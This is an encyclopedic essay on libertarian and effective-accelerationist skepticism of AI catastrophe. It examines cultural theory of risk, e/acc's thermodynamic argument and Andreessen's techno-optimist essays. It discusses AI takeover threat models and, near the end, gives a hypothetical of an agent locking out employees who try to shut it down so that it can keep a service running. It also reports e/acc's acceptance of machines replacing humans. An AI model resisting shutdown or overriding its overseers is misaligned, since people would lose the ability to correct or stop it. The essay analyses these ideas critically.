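# Libertarian and Accelerationist Skepticism of AI Catastrophe

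## The individualist worldview and what cultural theory predicts about AI

Libertarian and accelerationist skepticism of AI catastrophe comes mostly from economists, investors and software engineers who favor free markets. An AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Most accounts of how one might happen begin with a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. A system that pursued something else, and could outwit the people trying to correct it, might permanently take over resources and institutions. Skeptics doubt that this will happen, or that governments could do anything useful about it.

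Surprisingly, much of the fear of AI catastrophe comes from technophiles, who expect new technology in general to do much more good than harm, rather than from people who dislike technology or business. Many of them also share the skeptics' distrust of government. Yet technophiles' estimates of the chance that AI ends humanity range from above 90% to far below 1%.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the cultural theory of risk in *Risk and Culture* (1982) to explain why people disagree about danger. They argued that people fear a danger when recognizing it supports the way of life they prefer. The theory makes a fairly definite prediction about libertarians and accelerationists, which at first sight is wrong about many of them.

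### Grid and group

Douglas came to the subject from the study of taboo. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, describe one of her cases. The Hima people of Uganda believed that contact between women and cattle would make the cattle sicken and die. The danger of losing cattle was real, but the explanation also kept men and women in separate roles. Douglas thought industrial societies did much the same when they decided whom to blame for pollution or accidents. In *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory* (posted 2023), Douglas recalls that Wildavsky could not understand why Americans had turned so angrily against nuclear power, in which they had shown great confidence only two decades before. He wanted a theory that would explain activists in California, while hers applied to Africa, so they compromised on a general theory.

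Cultural theory describes social life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much membership in a group binds a person. It binds a monk almost completely and a parishioner who attends once a year very little. "Grid" is how much imposed roles and rules bind a person, whatever groups they belong to. Tansey and O'Riordan, borrowing from an earlier theorist, say that group limits whom one deals with and grid limits how. Combining high and low values of each gives four worldviews.

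| Worldview | Grid | Group | Everyday example | Typical view of nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | A household with fixed seats at table, where the youngest always goes to bed first | Robust up to a limit, so rules must keep people within it |
| Individualism | Low | Low | A household where each child bargains over bedtime | Resilient; it recovers from most knocks |
| Egalitarianism | Low | High | A commune with no ranks inside and a firm line against outsiders | Fragile; small pushes can ruin it |
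| Fatalism | High | Low | A prisoner, bound by rules and belonging to nothing | Capricious; planning is no use |

The examples come from Douglas's history and her essay for The American Interest, *Natural Symbols (1973)* (2007). Individualism here means preferring a society of free competition and voluntary exchange, with few imposed ranks or group duties. Libertarians fit it about as well as anyone, and at least one theorist has labeled that corner of the diagram "libertarianism". According to Douglas, Wildavsky prided himself on belonging there. She also conceded in The American Interest that her and Wildavsky's disdain for environmental activists had shown in their book, which was awkward for a theory meant to correct for investigators' own biases.

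### From a disliked authority to a doubted danger

Once people accept that an activity endangers everybody, they have grounds for restricting it and for blaming whoever does it. Some authority has to impose the restrictions, perhaps an agency, a panel of experts or a treaty body, and belief in the danger raises its standing at the expense of the people under it. People who already want that authority to be stronger therefore have a motive to believe in the danger, while those who dislike it have a motive to doubt it. Both groups then give more credit to the evidence that suits them, usually without noticing.

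In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law professor Dan Kahan describes the theory's predictions about how people react to environmental and technological hazards, its standard example. Individualists should dismiss such hazards, because taking them seriously would lead to limits on commerce and industry, which they value. Hierarchists should hear warnings about the hazards as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already see commerce as a source of unfair inequality, so they should readily believe that it also harms the environment.

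Individualists still fear some dangers. In an article for Econlib, Aaron Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky describe a study in which individualists were relaxed about technology and social deviance but greatly feared war, which stops trade and leads to conscription. By the same reasoning, an individualist could be quite alarmed about a surveillance state using AI but unconcerned about a private laboratory losing control of its product. Aaron Wildavsky also defended learning from harm by trial and error as a policy, and that argument has to be judged separately from the psychology.

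The pattern shows up clearly in American opinion about climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked 1,540 adults to rate the risk from 0 to 10. Respondents who scored in the top half on both hierarchy and individualism gave it 3.15 on average, while those in the bottom half on both, whom the researchers call egalitarian communitarians, gave it 7.4. The same two groups split over nuclear power. The gap over climate change was wider among people who did better on tests of science and numerical reasoning. The correlations behind that finding are small (concern rose with test scores in one group, r = 0.08, and fell in the other, r = −0.12), but they are evidence against blaming the disagreement on ignorance. They are also a reason not to assume that engineers and economists arguing about AI are unaffected by their cultural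 values.

Kahan and colleagues suggest that the behavior makes sense for each individual. One person's opinion about the climate has no effect on the climate, but it can considerably affect how their coworkers treat them. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who worries about carbon dioxide, for example, may suffer socially for it.

A survey of this kind cannot show that people are resisting the *remedy*, but an experiment by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reported in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, comes closer. About 3,000 people in the United States and England first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions; in another, they called for investment in geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate); the third was about traffic lights. Everyone then read the same alarming article on climate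 science and was asked how sound it was. The cultural groups disagreed less about the science after reading about geoengineering. Subjects who read about geoengineering were also slightly more worried about climate change than those who read about traffic lights, so the technical remedy had not simply reassured everybody.

If the result carries over to AI, individualists should be more receptive to a warning paired with a proposal for better engineering than to the same warning paired with a proposal for a licensing agency.

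### Measuring a worldview

The earliest questionnaires came from Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, who drew his items from surveys of residents of San Francisco and Oakland. *Theories of Risk Perception* (Wildavsky and Dake, 1990) was among the first papers to report results from them. Dake scored hierarchy, egalitarianism and individualism separately, and later added fatalism. The individualism items included support for less regulation of business and the statement "Private profit is the main motive for hard work." Answers to the items within a scale often correlated poorly. Quite a few people also scored high on scales that were supposed to exclude each other, which is a problem because the theory makes no prediction about someone who is, for example, both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

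Kahan and his collaborators replaced the separate scores with two continuous scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one from individualism to communitarianism, which together give each respondent a single position on a map. The scales are reliable in American samples, with a Cronbach's alpha regularly above 0.70. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related items and has a maximum of 1.

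Kahan's version, which he calls cultural cognition, changes the theory as well as the questionnaire. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold beliefs about risk because those beliefs sustain a way of life. Many social scientists distrust such functional explanations, since a way of life can't act to preserve itself. Kahan locates the cause in individual psychology, chiefly in "identity-protective cognition", the unconscious habit of fitting one's beliefs to those of the people one identifies with. He also drops fatalism, replacing Douglas's example of prisoners with the Marlboro Man, who resents outside interference with his ranch and runs it by strict rank. Kahan treats a worldview as a fairly stable personal trait, whereas the anthropologist Steve Rayner thought it belonged to institutions, so that people change their arguments as they move between them.

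Kahan's hierarchy scale affects how libertarians are classified, because it measures views on women's rights, racial discrimination and the traditional family. A programmer who wants the government out of everything and has no interest in traditional rank would score as an *egalitarian* individualist, and so would belong to neither of the two groups whose climate ratings differed by more than four points. In that study, hierarchy and individualism each separately predicted lower concern, with coefficients of −0.46 and −0.30. The theory therefore still predicts that the programmer will discount technological hazards, but by less than the four-point gap suggests.

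Researchers disagree about how much worldviews explain. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that in a national survey of 1,800 Americans, worldviews predicted perceptions of various risks better than sex, race, income, education, personality or party did. European results look much weaker. In *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998) gave Dake's questionnaire to 1,022 people, asked about 20 risks, and found correlations that were statistically significant but very weak. Tansey and O'Riordan cite another study in which the higher correlations reached only 0.34, which would account for about 12 percent of the variation, and only 14 percent of respondents fitted one of the four types unambiguously. Kahan answers that items written for Americans may not mean the same thing elsewhere, which is fair, but the theory is still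 best supported in the United States.

Using the theory to explain opposition to AI regulation is also somewhat circular. One item on Kahan's individualism scale reads "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." Anyone who agrees with that will probably oppose regulating AI companies, so attributing their opposition to their worldview explains little. The theory is only really tested when people are asked how dangerous AI is.

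### The prediction for AI, and the people who do not fit it

Cultural theory seems easy to apply to AI. Competing private firms build it for profit. The remedies that worried people usually propose are licenses, limits on computing power, an enforced pause or an international treaty, all of which give power to a government or to a body above governments. The theory therefore predicts that individualists will think catastrophe unlikely, egalitarians will find it believable, and hierarchists will wait to hear from the official experts. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), an analysis of Pew survey data, also infers from the theory that people's perceptions of risk should correlate across hazards, so someone who is relaxed about nuclear reactors should also be relaxed about AI.

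Kahan describes an experiment on nanotechnology that suggests when such a split might open. About 80 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and without further information, people with different worldviews rated it similarly. After reading a balanced account of its risks and benefits, 86 percent of hierarchical individualists thought the benefits outweighed the risks, compared with 23 percent of egalitarian communitarians. A general disposition toward technology and business was enough to produce these reactions, without any prior opinion about nanotechnology.

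Safety-minded technophiles are a difficulty for cultural theory. They favor technology in general but think advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe. Many of them dislike most regulation and are relaxed about nuclear reactors but frightened of AI, a pattern of fears that the theory does not predict.

Defenders of cultural theory can reasonably say that it describes a tendency, with exceptions. Kahan's version can explain some of those exceptions. If the pressure to conform comes from peers, a person whose friends all take AI risk seriously will find it socially difficult to dismiss, whatever their politics. This may well be true of some people, but it weakens the theory considerably, because a person's social circle then predicts their fear of AI, and knowing that they are an individualist no longer helps much.

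A bolder defense of cultural theory would reclassify the people who worry about AI as egalitarians. Douglas and Wildavsky, with the environmental movement of the 1970s in mind, argued that voluntary groups without ranks have trouble keeping members, and that a vast outside danger, even a very improbable one, helps hold them together. Someone could say the same of the close-knit communities where worry about AI grew up, and call them egalitarian enclaves whose members merely talk like libertarians. But if worrying about AI is what qualifies a person as a member of an enclave, no observation could count against the theory, so the claim needs evidence on grid and group that makes no reference to AI. Tansey and O'Riordan mention possible measures from earlier work, such as how often members meet and what share of their time they spend inside the group, but warn that the data would be very hard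 to collect.

A simpler possibility is that some individualists found the arguments for catastrophe convincing despite their politics. Douglas largely ruled this out. She illustrated her history with a cheerful pioneer and a holy man prophesying disaster, and wrote that "no new facts will change the opinions" of either. Libertarians who changed their minds about AI would be counterexamples, and perhaps slight evidence that the arguments have merit, although people also change their minds for bad reasons. The skeptics' arguments also have to be judged on their merits, because a motive for doubting a danger does not show that the danger is real.

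### Unlikely, made worse by regulation, or not so bad

Three quite different claims pass for skepticism about AI catastrophe, and cultural theory bears on them unequally.

Some skeptics say that catastrophe is unlikely. This forecast depends on factors such as how quickly one AI system could outstrip all the others and how hard alignment turns out to be. Cultural theory was built to explain claims like this one, about how large a danger is.

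Others grant that catastrophe is possible but say that regulation would make things worse. A person might put the risk at 10 percent and oppose a licensing law because they expect it to raise the risk to 15 percent, perhaps by concentrating the strongest systems in a few politically favored firms. A common form of this worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to regulate. Distrust of government is an explicit premise of this argument, so there is no need to look for it as a hidden influence on how someone reads the evidence. A libertarian who accepts a high risk and still rejects the usual remedy is a problem for cultural theory, which predicts that disliking the remedy should make the risk hard to believe in.

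The last claim is that it would not be bad for AI to replace humans. People who make this claim may expect machines to inherit the future and regard them as worthy descendants. Estimates of how likely replacement is cannot refute them, because they accept replacement and deny that it would be a loss. Cultural theory explains little here, because it addresses disagreements about whether a harm will occur among people who agree that it would be harmful.

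One person can hold more than one of these views, but each needs a different reply. Evidence that alignment is hard does not address the worry that a regulator will be captured, and a well-designed regulator would not satisfy someone who would welcome the machines. People with any of these views would say "no" to a survey question about whether the government should slow AI down, so that question alone cannot distinguish them.

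## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI and markets to develop as fast as possible and opposes restraints on them. Its main manifesto contains versions of all three skeptical claims: that a bad outcome is unlikely, that control would make things worse, and that machines would be acceptable successors to humanity. More unusually, its founders claim to derive their politics from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy.

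### Founders and sources

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in May 2022, in a post that he admits was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. Forbes later revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist and quantum computing researcher. Another founder writes as bayeslord. Several well-known investors adopted the label, including Marc Andreessen, who later borrowed from e/acc in his own manifesto.

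Verdon described the movement's founding in a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He felt watched while working on secret projects at Google X, so he opened an anonymous account and began "thinking in public". After a long group conversation on Twitter, he and a few others wrote up some notes. He and bayeslord then wrote a fuller statement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which appeared in July 2022, around the time he founded the computer chip company Extropic. He described Beff Jezos as a character. Twitter rewarded extreme opinions, so he took the position furthest from the worry about AI he found in the Bay Area. His tweets are therefore a poor guide to what he believes, but he meant the *Notes* as philosophy, and it seems fair to hold him to them.

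In a footnote, the founders credit the English philosopher Nick Land with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land's accelerationism, which goes back to the 1990s, treated capitalism as a process with its own direction that people carry forward but do not control. Verdon still called himself "Landian" in this sense in 2026. E/acc added the attempt to ground the idea in recent physics.

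### The argument in six steps

The *Notes* are a long list of loosely connected points. Put in order, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Matter driven by a source of energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and dissipates it, meaning that it turns the energy into heat that can do no further work.
2. Life and intelligence are cases of this tendency. Living things replicate because more copies dissipate more energy, and intelligence helps them find more of it.
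3. Capitalism is a form of intelligence as well. Firms and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which flow to the ones most useful to civilization.
4. A population adapts faster when its members vary more.
5. Central control suppresses variety, because planners have to simplify a system before they can steer it.
6. People should therefore accelerate the development of technology and markets, and resist attempts to slow it down.

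Verdon and bayeslord call this following the "will of the universe". Versions of the argument also appear outside the movement. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes the growth of computation as a physical imperative and rejects halting it with "an unequivocal no", even though the paper is about the danger of overloading the biosphere.

### What Jeremy England showed

The first step of the founders' argument relies on "dissipative adaptation," a theory that Jeremy England, a physicist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built on a result by the chemist Gavin Crooks.

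The laws that govern single particles work equally well forward and backward, yet everyday events run in only one direction. Crooks (1999), in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation for free energy differences*, derived an exact relation between the two directions. He gives the example of a gas in a cylinder whose walls stay at a constant temperature. Somebody pushes a piston in, compressing the gas, and the molecules follow some path. In the reverse process the piston moves out at the same rate. In the form that England uses, the relation is:

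P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings along the path, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The quantity kT is roughly the energy of one molecule's random motion. A path that releases heat equal to kT is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times as likely. The relation holds however hard the piston drives the gas, as long as the surroundings stay at a fixed temperature and the particles obey a condition called microscopic reversibility.

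Verdon and bayeslord cite a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that conflates several results. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains that Christopher Jarzynski's relation connects the work done in a fast, messy process to a quantity defined for slow, reversible ones, which offers a way to measure that quantity. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium. More seriously, they write that the theorem shows the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, but the exponential in Crooks's formula compares a path with the same path run backward, not one future with another.

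England (2012) first applied this physics to living things in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which derives a minimum for the heat that something must release when it copies itself. The minimum rises if the copying is faster or the copies are more durable, since both make the process harder to reverse. He estimated that an *E. coli* bacterium dividing every 20 minutes releases less than three times the minimum, which is remarkably efficient for something so complicated. For a self-replicating RNA molecule, the minimum is about 7 kilocalories per mole and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it by the same reaction at the same speed would require 16, more than the reaction can supply. The need to release more heat is a handicap in this example. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) re-derives England's result by another route and says cautiously that a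 replicator that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow faster".

Dissipative adaptation is a bolder idea, and it does compare different futures. Suppose that a system starts in arrangement i and can end in either j or k, which have the same energy. Applying Crooks's relation to both routes and dividing gives:

P(i→j) / P(i→k) = [P*(j→i) / P*(k→i)] × [⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ on the way to k / ⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ on the way to j]

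P* is the probability of the return trip when the outside force runs in reverse, W is the work that the system absorbs from that force, and the angle brackets mean an average over possible paths. The first bracket reflects how easily the system can move between the arrangements. The second is larger when the paths to j reliably absorb more work. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, supposes that many of the vast number of possible arrangements will be equally easy to reach. The most likely of those will then be the ones that absorbed unusually large amounts of work as they formed. Energy from outside pushes the system over a barrier that it could hardly cross by random jiggling, and once that energy has escaped as heat, it cannot push the system back.

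One experiment that England cites offers some evidence for this. Researchers put 40 conducting beads in oil under a strong voltage. The beads tended to gather into branching structures, and the rate of dissipation rose as they did. According to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the e/acc founders cite *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and colleagues. The 2014 paper stresses that the argument needs no self-replication or natural selection, which may explain its appeal to people who want to apply it to companies.

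England claims much less than e/acc does. He calls the assumption about equally reachable arrangements a speculative hypothesis that needs testing in particular systems. He also warns that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy may stop being able to absorb it, as when a sound makes a goblet vibrate until it shatters. Close to equilibrium, the steady state is the one that produces the *least* entropy. In *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, Marsh (2022) considers dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial", partly because a path that is more likely than its own reverse need not be more likely than a completely different path. Marsh also describes a simulated chemical system from *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) in which absorbing energy caused lasting change but left the system worse at absorbing energy.

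### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

The founders' case for competition rests on a theorem by the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher. In the theorem's simplest form, offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly, and natural selection raises a population's average fitness each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness.

If members of one group leave 1.0 offspring each on average, and members of another group of equal size leave 1.2, the average fitness is 1.1. Each group is 0.1 away from that average, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. After one generation, the faster-growing group makes up about 54.5 percent of the population and the average has risen by 0.009, to about 1.109. If the groups had started at 0.9 and 1.3, with the same average, the increase would have been about 0.036, four times as large. Selection also uses up variety. Once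 nearly everyone belongs to the faster-growing group, improvement stops until something new appears. This is the sound part of e/acc's argument, and the way large firms can stagnate makes it plausible.

But the variance in the theorem is variance in *fitness*, so a thousand kinds of organism that all reproduce at the same rate contribute nothing to it. More variance is also not always an improvement. If a third group of the same size joins the original two, with a fitness of only 0.2, the average drops to 0.8. It then rises quickly, by about 0.23 in one generation, mostly because the third group is dying off, but it is still lower than it was before that group joined.

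Fitness in Fisher's theorem also means only the rate of replication. When a drug-resistant strain spreads through a hospital, the average fitness of the bacteria goes up and the patients get worse. An AI system that copied itself rapidly and ignored people would be very fit in this sense. People who fear AI catastrophe could accept the theorem without changing their minds, since a population of machines that outcompetes humans is one of the things they fear.

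A defender of e/acc might answer that markets tie growth to welfare, because a firm grows by selling people what they want. Verdon similarly told Manifold that capitalism turns self-interest into a sort of "emergent altruism". This link often holds while the customers are people with money and alternatives, but it would be a weaker protection in an economy where AI systems did most of the work and traded mainly with each other.

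### From molecules to policy

The step from driven particles to economies is mostly analogy. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, notes that societies use more energy as they grow, even while using it more efficiently, and thinks this fits England's picture "at least crudely". He writes "Who knows" about whether a general law of thermodynamics is responsible. Crooks's formula does not help in choosing between economic systems, because a single joule of heat at body temperature makes the exponent about 2 × 10²⁰. Any economy, with or without a licensing agency for AI, is therefore overwhelmingly unlikely to run backward.

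The step from life to intelligence has somewhat better support. *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) starts from the result that when a system stores information about its surroundings, the part that does not help predict the future sets a minimum on the energy the system wastes. Pressure to be efficient therefore favors systems that predict well. In this account, intelligence helps a system waste *less* energy, though e/acc's founders could reply that an efficient system can grow larger and use more energy in total.

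Even if all of this held, thermodynamics would not determine how fast anything should happen. Burning firewood releases energy, but the wood can sit in a shed for years because it needs heat to ignite. England's minimum heat for replication is higher when replication is faster, so e/acc is right that speed has a place in the physics. But the formula gives only the least heat that a bacterium must release to divide in, for example, 20 minutes. It does not predict whether the bacterium will take 20 minutes or 40.

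Verdon has a better reply, "accelerate or die", by which he means that countries and firms that slow down will lose to those that don't, so anyone who wants a say in the future has to keep up. This is a serious argument, but it is about rivalry and doesn't depend on thermodynamics. It also leaves open whether rivals could agree to slow down together, and whether humans would be among the winners if they didn't agree.

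The claim that progress is inevitable is also in tension with the call to help it along. Verdon told Manifold that people lack the power to stop progress, but in the same interview he warned that a world government might stifle it. His answer is that people can still choose how much suffering and oppression there is on the way. That seems right, but people who want AI safety rules would say the same, and physics doesn't settle who is correct.

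### Whether the universe's preferences matter

Even if the universe did favor civilizations that use more energy, it would not follow that people ought to want them. A commenter under the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. Refusing to treat her would be terrible medical practice even if the doctor were right about the soil.

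Verdon replies that ordinary human values are unreliable measures. In the Manifold interview he described pleasure and pain as "biased and noisy" estimates of whether an organism will persist, since pain usually signals a danger of dying. He would rather measure persistence directly, along with the capture of free energy (energy available to do work). He thinks this would avoid absurd goals such as a society that drugs itself into bliss. On this view, the best measure of progress is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use.

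He may well be right about where pain comes from, but the origin of a feeling doesn't determine what is worth caring about. Hunger evolved because it keeps animals alive, but a person who enjoys dinner with friends isn't making a mistake about the purpose of eating. Physics supplies many quantities that one could maximize, and physics alone gives no way to determine which of them is good. Hsu tried to help by imagining aliens who judge humanity by the energy it captures to do "non-trivial things", as opposed to sunlight merely warming a planet. But deciding what counts as non-trivial requires the kind of value judgment that the measure was supposed to replace.

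A related fear is that very capable AI might replace humans yet experience nothing, leaving a future with great achievements and nobody to enjoy them. Verdon and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about such "zombie" intelligence because it would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious forms, but they give no evidence. Elsewhere in the *Notes* they assume that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, which would make highly intelligent zombies impossible.

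The best case for it is probably that evolution produced conscious animals even though brains use a lot of energy, so consciousness may serve some useful function. But evolution was working with neurons, and engineers may solve the same problem without consciousness, just as aircraft fly without flapping. Neither side can easily cite England, who avoids the word "consciousness" as too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016). In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), a self-described radical libertarian embraces the "will of the universe" but suspects that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

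### No allegiance to biology

Verdon and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Some in the movement, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists and expect intelligence to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. Verdon and bayeslord compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes around the earth. They add that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its successors.

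This argument partly accepts the outcome that other people call catastrophe. The founders do not call for human extinction, and they would be satisfied with a future in which people and machines flourish together. But nothing in their six steps makes the disappearance of humans a loss, provided that the successors are intelligent and keep growing. The manifesto offers little comfort to anyone who thinks human extinction would be terrible, because the founders predict that civilization will succeed in a sense that does not require any people.

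Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who doesn't care how impressive the successors are if humans go away. Verdon answered that he understands the feeling, because evolution has selected people to want their genes and ideas to persist, but that one should step back from that competition and view it impartially. He expects every path to happen somewhere: engineered humans, people merged with machines, and machines with no tie to humans. He thinks a population that stays as it is will gradually become unfit and die out.

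Even so, The New Atlantis reports that both of the movement's founders have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord calls this work "reliability engineering". In 2026 Verdon said he also wanted to align humans with the persistence of machines, and hoped for a symbiosis in which neither is a parasite on the other.

### How Verdon argued in 2026

In the interview with Manifold, Verdon spent less time on physics than on two dangers that he attributes to the people he calls "doomers".

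One is that predictions of doom may fulfill themselves. He calls this "hyperstition", a term from Land's circle for an idea that helps make itself real. He argues that brains steer the world toward what they expect, so people obsessed with AI catastrophe make it more likely. He compares them to researchers who study dangerous viruses and then let one escape. He also thinks vivid stories about human-level AI persuaded the heads of the leading laboratories that it would be an immensely valuable product. And he says that if AI systems ever come to care about their own survival, humans who want to bomb data centers will give them a reason to be hostile.

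The point about the laboratories is plausible, since warnings can attract attention and money to the thing they warn about. But that doesn't show that people would be safer if they stopped thinking about the danger, as Verdon recommends. In the same interview, he imagines a stagnant civilization that convinces itself asteroids are not a problem, and an asteroid wipes it out. He could fairly reply that people's beliefs can affect AI, because people build it, but can't affect asteroids. But engineers also build bridges, and they prevent collapses largely by thinking about how bridges collapse. Whether worry about AI causes more accidents than it prevents is an empirical question that his examples do not settle.

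He also fears concentrated power. He considers a large gap in AI capabilities between one actor and everyone else "the greatest danger". He and Hsu agree that to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, somebody would have to control computing everywhere, which would take something like a world government. Its officials would hold the strongest AI and could use it to manufacture consent, leaving democracy an illusion. Verdon says he believes that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is a good person, but that a central point of control attracts people who are not, and they need to capture only that one point. He would rather spread AI widely through open-source models. He proposes extending the First Amendment to "synthetic speech" and adding a right to own computing power, modeled on the Second Amendment.

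This is a stronger argument than the one from thermodynamics, and many people who fear AI catastrophe share the worry behind it. It assumes that AI will be powerful enough to let its owners dominate a whole population. If it is that powerful, it matters a great deal whether the owners can control it. Verdon replies that current systems have "little to no interest" in their own persistence, since they start up, read their notes, do some work and shut down. He grants that developers could build them differently. A balance among many AI systems might stop any one from taking over, but it would not by itself ensure that the systems together leave humans in charge.

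Hsu suggested a compromise in which society would accept as much variety as possible while reducing the chance of outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon rejected it, saying that disruptive inventions come from the extremes of the distribution and that cutting off the extremes would freeze the current system. Regulators often can't tell in advance which experiments will help and which will harm. But very good and very bad outcomes are different events, and people routinely try to reduce the risk of one without giving up the other, as investors do when they spread their money across companies. Learning by experiment also requires somebody to survive the failures. If one failed AI project could kill everyone, humanity would in effect be a population of one, with no variation for selection to act on, and Fisher's theorem would give no reason to expect improvement.

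Verdon told Manifold that he once favored pure decentralization but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argues that because little information reaches the top of a hierarchy, the top should make only a few broad decisions, much as the Federal Reserve sets an interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI," he said, but he thought that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that no regulation was best for now. He also admitted to a bias. His company, Extropic, is developing chips that he hopes will deliver 10,000 times more intelligence per watt, so it would benefit if AI were built as fast as possible.

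## Techno-optimist manifestos from venture capital

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was already well known for a 2011 essay predicting that software companies would take over much of the economy. In 2023 he published two essays in favor of building AI quickly, *Why AI Will Save the World* in June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October. He uses "techno-optimism" to mean the view that technology and markets are the main source of human progress and that nobody should slow them down.

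The manifesto lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but Andreessen does not share their calm about machines replacing humanity. He writes that the machines "work for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology. His optimism therefore depends on a future without humans being unlikely, whereas Verdon can say that such a future might still be a success.

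### Catastrophe in the two essays

Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* that Andreessen wrote the June essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington. He considers five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He accepts only the last. He adds what he calls the greatest danger, that China will dominate AI and spread its methods of controlling populations.

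He proposes to deal with criminals by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defense, and with China by developing AI faster. Like Verdon, he thinks stopping AI would take something like a world government. The cultural theory of risk fits him fairly well, since he takes seriously the dangers that more technology can address and dismisses as absurd the one that would justify restricting it. According to UnHerd, he has also said that political control of AI could be a thousand times more dangerous than political control of social media.

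The October manifesto contains much less argument about catastrophe. Andreessen says he believes in neither utopia nor apocalypse, and he lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralization. He also attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its makers can show it is safe. He says the principle would have prevented nearly all progress since fire and did prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power.

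Andreessen's conclusions were much the same in 2026. On January 1 his firm re-aired his 2023 conversation with Horowitz about the manifesto. In May he argued that AI's long-term effects would be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*. In June he described regulation and other institutional obstacles as bigger barriers to progress than the technology itself (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*).

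One argument seems to have become more prominent. In an April podcast summarized in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), Andreessen said that utopians and doomers both expect change to come too fast, because a world of 8 billion people is messy. In the manifesto, he had looked forward to an "intelligence takeoff" that would raise human capabilities to unimagined heights. The newer claim is more modest and easier to defend, since hospitals and courts do adopt technology slowly. It is less reassuring about catastrophe, because an AI system that broke into computers would not depend on such institutions adopting it.

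### AI is not alive

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that animals have drives because evolution favored those that fought to survive, while AI has no such history and consists of code that people build, own and control. He concludes that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Toasters are a convenient example for him because they don't adapt to reach an outcome. A chess program isn't alive either, and probably doesn't want anything, but it adjusts to its opponent's moves and beats most people who play it. For safety purposes, a system has a goal if its actions keep tending toward some outcome even when circumstances change. Developers deliberately build AI agents to work this way, since an agent that stopped at every obstacle would be useless.

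Harm then requires only that an AI have the means to pursue a goal that conflicts with what people need. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a service running whatever happens. Employees who try to shut the agent down are an obstacle to its task, so if it can lock them out, it has a reason to do so, even if it doesn't fear death. Andreessen can't easily deny that AI has goals in this sense, because he calls AI a "universal problem solver" in the manifesto.

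His point about evolution is still partly right. Developers select AI systems for being useful, and a system that resisted correction would usually be a bad product, so there is no good reason to assume that AI will have an animal's instinct to survive. But the tendencies an AI does have depend on how people train it, and nobody can infer them from the fact that it is made of code.

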